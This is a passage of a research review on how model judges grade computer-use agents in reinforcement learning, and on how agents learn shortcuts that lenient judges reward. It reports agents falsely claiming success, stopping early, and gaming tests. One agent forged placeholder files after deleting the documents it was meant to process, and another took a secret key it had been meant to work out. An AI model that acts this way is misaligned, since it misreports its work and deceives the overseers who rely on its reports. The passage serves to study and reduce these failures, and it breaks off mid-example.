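Both this result and the one for CUAJudge show that agents learned something their judges wrongly accepted. Neither shows which behavior it was, so it could have been early stopping, false claims, near misses or a mixture. ZeroGUI comes closest to testing a single error. Hiding the agent's responses from the judge slightly raised the trained agent's success rate, but Yang and colleagues did not compare how often each agent claimed to have finished.

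### Habits whose cause is unknown

Trained agents show several of the behaviors that a lenient judge would reward, but this doesn't prove that a judge taught them.

The OpenWebRL agent's runs on test tasks, for example, shrank from an average of 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 rounds of training with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The share of steps in which it reasoned about an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, according to a keyword search. These changes probably mainly reflect greater skill, rather than a learned habit of stopping early and making excuses, because the agent's test success rose at the same time. The judge also couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so writing about obstacles there could not help it pass unless it repeated the point in its final answer. However, models also judged the tests, and they may have missed some runs that ended too soon.

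ZeroGUI trained UI-TARS-7B and tested it on OSWorld, which includes 30 impossible tasks that an agent passes by reporting that they can't be done. The published averages imply that the agent passed about 27 of these before training and 21 afterward, while its success on possible tasks rose. Yang and colleagues suggest two causes for the drop: false successes may have made the agent overconfident, and the judge may have lacked the software knowledge to recognize impossible tasks. The drop may not be entirely bad, because an agent that gives up too readily also does well on impossible tasks.

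False closing claims are common in commercial models. In Advani's customer-service data, the share of failures that ended with one ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model's written reasoning often justified the claim instead of checking it. The companies don't publish the full details of their training rewards, so the cause of these differences is unknown.

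Advani's AppWorld data suggest that agents can develop the habit of falsely reporting success without a judge. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an outcome, it recorded success in 76%. In many of these runs, the agent looked up information, changed nothing and then reported that the task was complete. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from 2023 and 2024, when few developers trained agents on judges' verdicts. If a model already makes false claims of success before such training, a judge that accepts them would reinforce an existing habit.

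Nam and colleagues often saw commercial agents answer from memory, and the cause of this behavior is equally uncertain. A judge that checks only whether an answer is plausible would reward it, but so would ordinary training on question answering, where the model has no page to visit. It is also unclear why agents take the first plausible search result. Fara-7B made more selection errors than a GPT-5 agent, but it is a much smaller model, which could explain the difference.

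*Tmax* (2026) describes two cases from an agent that works in a text terminal. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the financial documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results table by hand, reasoning that the test probably checked only the final state. In the other, it took a secret key directly from a program instead of working it out, and called this cheating in its own reasoning. Both runs scored zero, so the test did not reward them. The agent behaved this way after reinforcement learning, but the two cases don't establish whether the training caused it.

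### Habits that developers expect

*MobileGUI-RL* (2025) warns that agents given a single reward at the end often learn to give up early. This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the agent nearly always fails a hard task, it gets zero whether it stops after three steps or thirty, so the reward gives it no reason to keep trying. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty that is largest for the earliest exits.

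*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) predicts a different shortcut for agents that write and test code. A judge determines part of their reward by deciding whether they followed a good working method, such as fixing an error and testing again. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. A web agent could similarly pretend to compare products by opening several of their pages.

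### What reduces these habits during training

Developers can make a shortcut harder by requiring evidence for every part of the task. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose judge originally passed any run that met one of several conditions. An agent trained this way needs to learn to meet only the easiest condition. The developers switched to a list of conditions that must all hold, each tied to a particular screenshot, and had the judge assess every run five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

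The report attributes the gain to more accurate measurement of the same goal, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new conditions from that of the repeated verdicts. The conditions probably mattered more, since Andrade and colleagues found that voting barely improved the detection of failures. Of the four judges compared in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), the one with criteria written for each task also produced the best phone agent, raising success from 19.7% to 23.9%.

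*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) targets false claims and excuses more directly. Its judging procedure does not rely on the agent's claim of success. In one part, the judge first decides whether the task was possible, then whether the agent completed it or correctly reported that it couldn't. An unfinished run counts as partly complete only if the agent did something specific to the task, such as entering the requested text; opening the right app is not enough. The developers use the verdicts on whole runs to sort training data, not as direct rewards. The agent's benchmark scores can't show how much each rule affected its habits.

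When Yang and colleagues included impossible tasks in ZeroGUI's training set, the agent passed 41.3% of the impossible test tasks in three everyday programs, compared with 22.1% when they left such tasks out. Its success on possible tasks was also slightly higher, at 25.4% against 24.2%, so the agent did not become more cautious at the expense of ordinary work.

Retraining the judge should help because an agent that improves also fails in new ways. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL as training its judge on the agent's current runs, but consider it an open problem whether such judges stay reliable over long training. In *RLAnything* (2026), the judge learns alongside the agent. On computer-use tasks, an agent trained only on this judge's scores for individual steps did better than one trained on programmed checks of the outcome. The improvement may not be due to retraining, because step scores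 also give an agent much more feedback than a single reward.

OpenWebRL offers a more direct comparison, although its judge was trained only once. Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 of their agents' runs, labeled by GPT-4.1. The agent reached 68.3% average success with this judge and 68.4% with GPT-4.1. The untrained Qwen judge that led to reward hacking also had eight billion parameters, so a small judge isn't necessarily easy to exploit. But a judge trained this way also learns GPT-4.1's mistakes, and its 89.8% agreement with GPT-4.1 can't reveal them. Retraining corrects a judge's errors only if the labels come from a source that doesn't share them.

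*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) keeps the judge unchanged, estimates its error rates on labeled runs, and adjusts each reward to compensate. Agents trained this way scored higher than agents trained on the raw verdicts in all six comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjustment can make learning more stable. But with fixed error rates, it shifts and scales all rewards equally, so a shortcut that got a higher reward than honest work still gets one. The paper also warns that the error rates may change as the agent improves.

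Penalties can discourage particular shortcuts. *Lean4AgenticRL* uses code to find repeated commands and commands that do nothing, and subtracts a point for each such step. A step without these faults gets zero, so the agent can't collect extra reward by taking more faultless steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* reports that this prevents most of the common tricks, but such penalties cover only tricks that someone has already thought of.

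Step limits stop an agent from earning reward through endless detours, but they also push it to finish early. In OpenWebRL, agents trained with a limit of 10 steps had success rates of 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.3% on a set of shopping tasks. With a limit of 15 steps, they reached 65.0% and 63.3%. Training first with 15 steps and then with 30 gave the best results, 67.0% and 64.0%. These success rates don't measure how often the agents made false claims or stopped early.

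Developers can also catch a habit as it forms by having people label fairly small samples of runs during training. Suppose a person labels 100 runs at the start of training and 100 at the end, and disagrees with the judge on a quarter of them. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the person's would typically shift by about 7 points by chance, so a 25-point shift like CUAJudge's would stand out.

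## Judges that read the recorded run more carefully

A judge with fewer systematic errors gives an agent fewer shortcuts to learn. Developers have tried to build such a judge by having it read a run in smaller steps. The most elaborate of these judges is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft released in April 2026.

### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

The verifier first writes a marking scheme from the request alone. For a request to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon, the scheme has three criteria: identify the recommended product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point of payment. An early version that wrote and applied the scheme in a single call tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Writing the scheme before seeing the run prevents this. The verifier then gives provisional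 scores based only on the agent's actions and text.

Next, a model rates every screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each criterion. In the face-wash run, the ratings singled out the tenth screenshot for the magazine's recommendation and the last one for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion and prefers later ones in a tie, because they are more likely to show the current state. It can therefore use a screenshot from the middle of a long run, and no single model call has to search through all the screenshots.

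A model then examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion. In the face-wash run, this step revealed that the agent had misspelled the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and the verifier took off a point.

The verifier uses this evidence to correct any wrong assumptions in the marking scheme, then scores the run against the whole scheme again. If the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshots. A difference between the new scores and the earlier text-only scores can reveal a claim the agent made without evidence.

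A separate call looks for side effects, which can't be anticipated when the scheme is written. One user only asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor on Amazon and AutoZone, but the agent also put the sensor in the cart. The verifier then decides the outcome and lists the agent's errors. Developers can run the last scoring steps several times and use the median score and the majority verdict.

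### Faults in the marking scheme

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better marking schemes. Earlier schemes often contained invented criteria, such as the ticket price in the Nashville concert task. In another task, the user wanted recent job listings for computer vision researchers in Seattle and a free Stanford course to prepare with. The run failed because the old scheme took off points for missing details such as the jobs' requirements and the course's syllabus. The new instructions forbid criteria for information the user did not request.

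Cascading errors occur when one mistake loses an agent points under several criteria. The agent that chose Timberlake as the longest surname in two boy bands lost points for that choice, but not under the next criterion, because it correctly looked up the net worth of the person it had chosen. If these were two of three equally weighted criteria and the agent met the third, its process score would be 0.67, instead of 0.33 if the mistake counted under both. The run still fails on outcome because the user got the wrong person's net worth.

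Conditional criteria, such as the seat price in the AirAsia task, also matter when a request includes a fallback. A user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. Suppose the scheme gives 2 points for searching and 4 for each kind of blueberry. An agent that finds and buys the organic ones should get 6 out of 6, but without the conditional rule it would get 6 out of 10 and fail.

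### Results on CUAVerifierBench

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B. In-house experts labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company with one author on the paper, labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run. The researchers also tested WebJudge and the judge that He and colleagues built for WebVoyager, each with an older model and with GPT-5.2.

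| Judge and model | 140 runs: failures passed | 140 runs: successes rejected | 106 runs: failures passed | 106 runs: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

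The 1% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers developed the verifier on the same 140 runs, over 32 rounds of changes. The 106 runs are a fairer test. The published rates imply that only 17 were successes. The Universal Verifier passed about 12 of the successes and 7 of the 89 failures, for a precision of about 62%. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o passed 15 successes and about 53 failures, for a precision of 22%.

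The labels for the 106 runs are also biased toward the Universal Verifier, because the annotators had read its reasons. The labels they gave before reading them imply about 30 successes instead of 17. Measured against those first labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the successes but passed only 5% of the failures, so its low false positive rate does not depend on its influence over the annotators.

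The older judges would also score better against the first labels, but probably not well enough to catch up. Even if the WebVoyager judge had passed all 13 runs that account for the difference, it would still have passed about 53% of the failures with GPT-4o and 16% with GPT-5.2.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for labels that people revised after seeing the verifier's reasons. With those labels, the verifier's Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.58, and the annotators' κ with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. With the first labels, the verifier's κ was only 0.39, while the annotators' was 0.57.

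### Is it the procedure or the model?

The researchers also conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its procedure and that a newer model helps the older judges only modestly. The results on the 140 runs support this, because WebJudge with GPT-5.2 passed fewer failed runs but rejected so many more successful ones that its accuracy fell from 72% to 64%.

The 106 runs support it less well. There, GPT-5.2 raised the WebVoyager judge's accuracy from 48% to 74%, but the judge also rejected one more successful run. Its κ rose from 0.13 to 0.36, about half the way to the Universal Verifier's 0.58.

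Running the Universal Verifier with older models better separates the effect of its procedure from the effect of the model. On the 140 runs, the verifier with GPT-4o passed 36% of failures and rejected 12% of successes, compared with 45% and 24% for the WebVoyager judge with the same model. With o4-mini, the verifier's rates were 15% and 25%, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. The procedure therefore reduced both kinds of error, but only a stricter model brought the false positive rate close to zero.

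The strictest model isn't always the best choice for training. When GPT-5.1 scored runs with marking schemes written by GPT-5.2, it passed 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes. GPT-5.2 passed none of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes. Recall minus false positive rate is almost the same for both, at 0.74 and 0.72. By Rad and colleagues' formula, GPT-5.2 would suit tasks the agent rarely solves, and GPT-5.1 would suit easier ones.

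The verifier also needs many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 calls, including 47 to rate the screenshots. Those 47 can run in parallel on a smaller model. The runs in OpenWebRL were much shorter, but grading all 43,200 of them this way would still take about a million calls.

### Two-step verification

Andrade and colleagues also have the model define success before it sees the run, but their method takes much less compute. The model first gets the request and the opening screenshot and describes what a good run should do. It then judges the run using this description. If the user wants the cheapest product of some kind, the description might include sorting by price and completing the checkout. The judge is then more likely to notice if the agent just added the first search result to the cart.

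The researchers think that models know what a task requires but often fail to apply this knowledge when they judge a run directly. A description of the requirements written beforehand can't be influenced by what the agent did.

| Model | Failures caught: one step | Failures caught: two steps | Successes passed: one step | Successes passed: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
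| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

*Results on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and OSWorld.*

Failure detection improved for all 14 models and settings, by 8 to 25 points. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 of them and rose by 3 points for o1. The method reduces agreement bias but doesn't remove it, since even GPT-5 judged 13% of the failures to be successes.

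Some of the lost recall may come from rejecting runs that succeeded by luck. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the programmed check passes the run, but the two-step judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices. The stricter verdict may be more useful for training, because buying the first result will usually fail on other tasks.

The model's own description also worked better than criteria people had written for the test. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of failures using its own description and 53% using the human criteria, and recall was almost the same.

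Andrade and colleagues then let the judge give an agent feedback while it worked. The agent succeeded on 54% of VisualWebArena tasks with the two-step judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 45% with no judge. They did not use the verdicts as rewards to train a web agent with reinforcement learning, so the method's effect on the habits an agent learns is unknown.

### Milestones and repeated audits

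*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into milestones, such as opening the camera and then taking the photo. One model picks the milestones, and a second compares the screens before and after each one. A third checks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and can send the work back. A fourth gives the verdict.

On 1,409 runs, the more careful judge averaged 5.1 points higher in precision and 13.0 points higher in recall than a judge that saw only the last two screens. One very poor result inflates the recall gain. With GPT-5-mini, the simpler judge passed only 2.9% of the successful runs.

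*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares OS-Themis with other judges and with its own system, which can also work from a recording alone. The VeriCUA system goes through the recording up to three times, looking for evidence for and against each requirement. The agent's claim to have finished can suggest where to look but can't confirm that a requirement was met. All the judges in the table used Gemini 3 Flash. The last row comes from the original OSReward study.

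| Judge | Accuracy, all OSReward runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, VeriCUA's baseline | 82.2% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| CUAJudge | 83.7% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| OS-Themis | 80.2% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| VeriCUA | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.3% |
| Single call, OSReward's prompt | 87.0% | 57.0% | 65.2% |

*Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures caught.*

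On the full set, VeriCUA did almost no better than the single call that Sun and colleagues used in OSReward. On the hard runs, its accuracy was 13 points higher but its balanced accuracy was only 3 points higher. Much of the gain in accuracy came from VeriCUA being stricter, which raises accuracy on the hard runs because 70% of them are failures. OS-Themis had higher accuracy than both single-call judges on the hard runs but lower balanced accuracy, so it was stricter without being better at telling successes from failures.

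A stronger model helped little on the hard runs. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed accuracy by −0.7 points for CUAJudge, +0.4 for OS-Themis and +2.7 for VeriCUA.

### When voting helps

Developers can also ask for several verdicts on the same run. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones.

| How the verdicts combine | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
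|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% |
| Independent errors, majority decides | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Independent errors, all three must pass the run | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Identical errors, either rule | 20% | 90% |

If three judges make independent errors, a majority vote reduces both false successes and false failures. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false successes but rejects more real ones. If the judges all make the same errors, the second and third verdicts add no information.

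Real judges fall between these extremes. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues rewarded a run only if the same model judged it successful four times out of four, which cut the false successes in their sample from 25 to 15.

If the four verdicts had been independent and every failed run equally easy to misjudge, at most about five false successes would have remained. Most of the 15 that did remain were probably runs that the model misjudged repeatedly. The rule removed many of the accidental errors but left the repeatable ones, which an agent can learn to exploit.

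Using different models doesn't solve this problem, because their errors overlap too, as the votes in OSReward showed.

### A judge trained to reject false successes

When Sun and colleagues trained their open judges, called OS-Shepherd, they left runs on which judges disagreed out of the training data instead of settling them by vote. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judges on false successes that the judges still sometimes marked as successful.

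The nine-billion-parameter version passed 14.0% of the failed runs in OSReward and rejected 13.4% of the successful ones. Before this training, the same Qwen model passed 40.1% and rejected 1.1%. On the hard runs, the share of failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of successes it passed fell from 98% to 66%. It also caught more failures on tests it had not trained on, so the improvement was not limited to OSReward. However, if all the strong judges wrongly passed a run, the agreement rule would keep it in the training data as a success.

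SeekJudge, from Wan and colleagues, is similar in size to OS-Shepherd and performed competitively with it on three sets of runs. Its untrained version had high recall but lower precision, so the procedure alone did not make a small model strict.

### Facts missing from the recording

Even a judge that reads the recording perfectly can't recover a fact that the recording doesn't contain. For example, an edited document looks the same on the screen whether or not the agent saved it, and an operation can fail without a visible warning.

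When VeriCUA judged recordings of WebArena runs, it could not settle 23% of them from the evidence it found, so it used an ordinary single-call verdict for those. It may have missed some evidence that was in the recordings. But if a recording never showed whether a file was saved, the judge would have to open the file to find out.

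## Judges that check the website or app for themselves

*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes a run in which an Ubuntu user asked an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb to stop notifications from appearing. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed before any screenshot showed whether the switch had moved. The agent then reported success, although even a careful reader of the recording could not have known whether the setting had changed.

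The judge in that study could use the computer after the agent had finished. It found no answer in the earlier screenshots, but a software-update notification was still on the desktop. It opened the notification panel, where the switch was off. It confirmed this with a few shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and marked the run as a failure.

An active judge opens or operates the app or website after the run, while a passive judge sees only the recording. Active checks can also prevent a successful run from being rejected. In one task from *Interactive Reward Agent* (July 2026), the agent had to copy a column of customer numbers in a spreadsheet and pad them with zeros to seven digits. It changed the file with a typed command, but the open spreadsheet window did not refresh. A GPT-5.5 judge that saw only the screenshots scored the run zero. When allowed to open the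 file, the same model found that every number was correct.

### What each judge may open and touch

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the request and writes a short checking task for an agent trained to operate phones. If the original task was to take two photos, the checking task is to find the newest photos in the gallery. The phone agent looks for them through the apps' own screens and summarizes what it saw. Gemini compares this with a summary of the original run and judges whether the run succeeded.

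The design relies on checking a task being easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, the phone agent completed 66.7% of the checks Gemini requested but only 53.6% of the original tasks, and the checks took about 6 steps instead of 15. The agent still failed to complete a third of the checks, which left Gemini to decide without the evidence it had requested.

VAGEN, the judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, is a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four tools. It can view any screenshot from the run, execute shell commands and Python code, and operate the computer with mouse and keyboard. On phones it has no shell or Python. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then looks at selected earlier screenshots, and checks the live system only if that evidence is inconclusive. The summary leaves out the agent's plans but keeps its descriptions of the screen, which can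 also be wrong.

The judge in *Interactive Reward Agent* lists the conditions that must hold at the end of the task. It then looks for evidence of each one with shell commands, tools that read documents, the accessibility tree, or clicks in the app. A condition without evidence counts as unmet. The reward is the share of conditions met, and a run passes if the reward is above 0.8. A run can therefore pass with one condition unmet, but only if the task has at least six conditions.

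*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes the acting agent collect the evidence. When it has finished, the agent picks a few actions from its run and submits each one, with the screen that followed, as proof. If the run contains no good proof, the agent can take extra steps to produce some, such as opening the list of transactions to show that a new expense is there. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, receives only this selection and the agent's final message, and is instructed to assume that nothing else happened.

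Having the agent submit its own evidence spares the judge from searching a long run, but it also lets the agent choose what the judge sees. An agent that put the right item in a cart and later removed it by mistake could submit the earlier screen as proof. The penalty for submitting too much evidence may also discourage the agent from including screens that would reveal the mistake.

### How much the extra look adds

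| Active judge | Model | Runs | Accuracy | Best passive judge or same model without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe (September 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Phone tasks, three agents | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 361 desktop tasks | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Interactive Reward Agent (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 321 desktop runs | 86.9% | 78.5% |

*The rows use different runs, so they do not rank the active judges. In the last two rows, the active and passive judges use the same model. SmartSnap reports no accuracy for its judge.*

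VAGEN showed the clearest reduction in false successes. The published figures imply that human labelers marked 125 of the 361 runs as failures. Of these, VAGEN passed about 14, the best passive judge about 30, and ProRe, which the researchers rebuilt with the same model, about 24. On phones, VAGEN's lead over ProRe shrank to two runs in 116.

Dai and colleagues also compared versions of their own judge on one agent's phone runs. Without checks by a phone agent, the judge passed 9 of 55 failed runs. With planned checks and a structured comparison of the findings, it passed 4. Both versions rejected 4 of the 61 successful runs. When the phone agent got only a generic question about the task's key states instead of planned checks, wrong rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9% of all runs. An agent that doesn't know where to look may find nothing, and the judge can mistake this for evidence that the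 task failed.

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, the gain came mainly from successful runs that a passive judge would have rejected. The active GPT-5.5 judge passed 8 of 169 failed runs and rejected 34 of 152 successful ones. A passive judge with the prompt from DigiRL passed 8 of 150 failed runs and rejected 61 of 171 successful ones. The test also suits active judges, because people could typically judge only 40 of its 321 tasks from the screen, and the others depended on saved files or hidden settings.

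It is unclear how much of this would carry over to websites, where a judge can click but cannot open a shell on the site's server. The Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 used shell commands for 83% of its tool calls. But removing VAGEN's shell and Python lowered its agreement with the programmed checks by only about one point, from 83.1% to 82.0%, while removing all interaction lowered it to 78.5%.

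Checking the website or app makes a judge more expensive to run. ProRe costs about 6.3 cents per run, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for the passive judges that Dai and colleagues tested. At that price, the 43,200 verdicts in OpenWebRL's training would have cost about $2,700 instead of $545. The Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900 tokens per run with GPT-5.5, about five times as many as the passive version. A few long searches raised the mean to 59,500.

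Agents trained with active judges have done well, though few experiments isolate the effect of the active checking. *Agentic Reward Modeling* trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks and changed only the judge. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, both active judges, and every passive judge produced a weaker agent. *Interactive Reward Agent* reports 34.0% on OSWorld for an agent trained with its active judge and 34.9% for one trained with programmed checks, but it did not train an agent with a passive judge for comparison.

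*SmartSnap* raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on AndroidLab's 138 phone tasks from 10.1% to 36.2%. Imitating larger models that also submitted evidence raised it to 26.8%, and reinforcement learning then let the model complete 13 more tasks. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B. The study did not use a passive judge for comparison, and a model judge also scored the final test.

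### VeriCUA: learning what to check and when to stop

An active judge has to decide what to look for and when it has seen enough. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) trains a small model to make both decisions. (It is a different system from the VeriCUA of Sun, Yu and colleagues, which judged the OSReward recordings.)

The judge is based on Qwen3-VL-4B. It reads the request, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run passes if all the checks are satisfied and fails if any is violated. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved checks to a separate model, the probe, which operates the app for up to 15 steps and returns updated marks with screenshots. The judge can use the probe up to twice. The probe does not change during training, so any improvement must come from the judge's choices.

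Well-chosen checks can make the search much shorter. In one task, the agent had to add speaking notes to every slide of a presentation. An untrained GPT-5.4 judge had the probe compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had it look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to fail the run. In another task, the trained judge's check included both the setting and the menu that contained it, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When the check included only the setting, the probe stopped after nine steps without finding it.

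Training a judge that checks the website or app for itself is harder than training the agent. For group-relative training, the developer can reset a task and give the agent several attempts from the same starting point. The judge, however, has to start from the state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state, since states that look identical in screenshots can contain different unsaved edits, and the judge's own clicks change the state further. The judge therefore gets one attempt at each final state, and the developer compares its reward with the rewards from other final states in the same batch.

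With only one attempt, nothing shows whether the judge would have been right without probing. The researchers build a preference into the reward instead.

| Judge's verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still unresolved, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge is right with probability *a* without probing and *b* after probing, its expected rewards are 1.7*a* − 0.7 and *b* − 0.3. Even if probing always led to the right verdict, the judge would get a higher expected reward by skipping it whenever *a* was above about 82%. This reward schedule saves computation, but it trains the judge to skip probing even when its verdict has up to about an 18% chance of being wrong.

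| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified Hard (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's passive judge, Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% |
| VAGEN, Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.34% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| VeriCUA's method, untrained Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% |
| VeriCUA's method, untrained GPT-5.4 | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% |
| VeriCUA, trained Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |

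*Agreement with programmed checks on 414, 100 and 100 runs.*

On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the checks on 74.09% of runs when it could not probe the app and on 82.00% when it could probe for up to two rounds. Most of the gain came from the first round. VAGEN did worse than ZeroGUI's passive judge when both used the 4B model, so access to the app helps only if the judge uses it well.

*VeriCUA* concludes that a judge's strategy matters more than its size. The phone results support this, but on OSWorld the untrained GPT-5.4 judge scored only 0.12 points below the trained judge. That judge was trained only on OSWorld, and its skill carried over poorly to the hard web tasks. Training raised its score there by 1.25 points, and it was still wrong about 37% of the time.

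An agent then trained on 206 desktop tasks using the judge's verdicts and was tested on those tasks and 74 new ones. It solved 132 of the 280 tasks (47.14%) at least once in four tries, up from 123 (43.93%) before training. It solved 127 when trained with ZeroGUI's judge and 128 when trained with the untrained version of VeriCUA. Differences of four or five tasks could easily be due to chance.

Active checking probably had little effect on that result, because the judge tried to use the probe in only 4.28% of its decisions during the agent's training. The judge agreed with the programmed checks 81.4% of the time. It wrongly rejected at most 4.6% of the runs and left very few unresolved, so most of its errors must have been false successes, perhaps partly because of the preference for skipping the probe.

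### When the judge changes or misreads the evidence

A judge that acts in the environment can change the state it is checking. Suppose an agent edits a document but doesn't save it. If the judge clicks Save to close a dialog box, the file now contains the edit, and the next check shows a success. Dai and colleagues tell their models to disregard anything that the judge's own agent saved or deleted. VAGEN has a read-only mode, but only a prompt and a second model enforce it, with no technical barrier. *Agentic Reward Modeling* recommends running such judges on isolated machines with limited permissions.

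The results of *Interactive Reward Agent* suggest that such interference is fairly common. The researchers ran the programmed checks after each judge had finished. The checks passed 171 of the 321 runs after a passive judge, but 164, 157 and 152 after active judges based on GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.5. The paper also mentions unstable apps and network delays as possible causes. But the researchers had kept only runs whose final state was stable over three replays, so the judges' own actions probably explain much of the difference.

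An active judge can look more accurate than it is. If it breaks a correct result and then marks the run as a failure, the test counts its verdict as right. In training, the agent would lose reward for the judge's mistake.

Some checks carry this risk by design. One judge tried to close and reopen VLC to find out whether a setting would survive a restart. Its clicks missed the close button, and it found the answer in a configuration file instead.

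A judge can also look in the right place and draw the wrong conclusion. In one run, the user asked for a picture to be mirrored in the image editor GIMP. The judge saw the flip in the undo history and passed the run, although the agent had never saved the result. In another run, the user asked for the Solarized Dark theme in the terminal. The judge found different dark colors and rejected the run, but the programmed check accepted any dark theme. The paper counts this as the judge's error, though the judge's reading is closer to what the user wrote.

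Some actions leave nothing for a judge to inspect afterwards. For example, a website may confirm once that it has received a message from a contact form and never show the message again. An active judge still needs to read the recording in these cases, because it is better evidence than the site. VAGEN's agreement with the programmed checks fell from 83.1% to 80.5% when it could not retrieve earlier screenshots.

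### Active judges on live websites

None of these five studies reports separate results for live websites. They mostly used virtual computers, emulated phones and copied sites, which researchers can reset if a judge does damage. *VeriCUA* left out all OSWorld tasks that need the internet. The closest test used 46 Chrome tasks from OSWorld. Dai and colleagues' judge was right on 43 of them, and the best passive judges were right on 40. Some OSWorld tasks use the internet, but Dai and colleagues did not analyze those separately.

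To check a cart on a live shopping site, the judge would need the agent's browser session. A cart usually belongs to one session or account, so a judge that opened the site in a fresh browser would find an empty cart and reject a successful run. If the judge took over the session, it could place orders or delete things in the user's name. SmartSnap avoids handing over the session because the agent collects the evidence while still logged in. A separate judge might also face a CAPTCHA that the agent did not, or find that the price or stock had changed since the run.

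Judges that check websites for themselves are better suited to research tasks, because they only have to read. The judges in Mind2Web 2 and AgentSearchBench check cited web pages, which are usually public, and opening them changes nothing. Dai and colleagues object that this method works only for prepared search tasks with web addresses to check. A judge can use a cited page to confirm the price of a sofa, but not that the agent put the sofa in the user's cart.

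## Copied and synthetic websites with programmed checks

A developer who owns the website can check what is in a shopping cart with one database query. Developers get such a website by copying a real one or having a model write a new one in a similar style. The agent still sees an ordinary shop or mail site in its browser, but the developer owns the server, the products and the customer accounts.

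Before each run, the developer restores a saved database, so every run in a group starts with the same prices and stock. Purchases involve no real money, so the agent can practice checkout, which developers usually forbid when training on live sites. Awadallah and colleagues built six synthetic sites to cover tasks that need a login or end in an irreversible step. The developer also has the database from before and after the run, so a program can compare the two.

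### One check, written out

Suppose the request is to buy the cheapest blue kettle. A check could look like this:

```
before = the shop's database at the start of the run
after  = the shop's database at the end of the run

kettles = products in before
          where type is "kettle" and color is "blue" and stock > 0
lowest  = the smallest price in kettles
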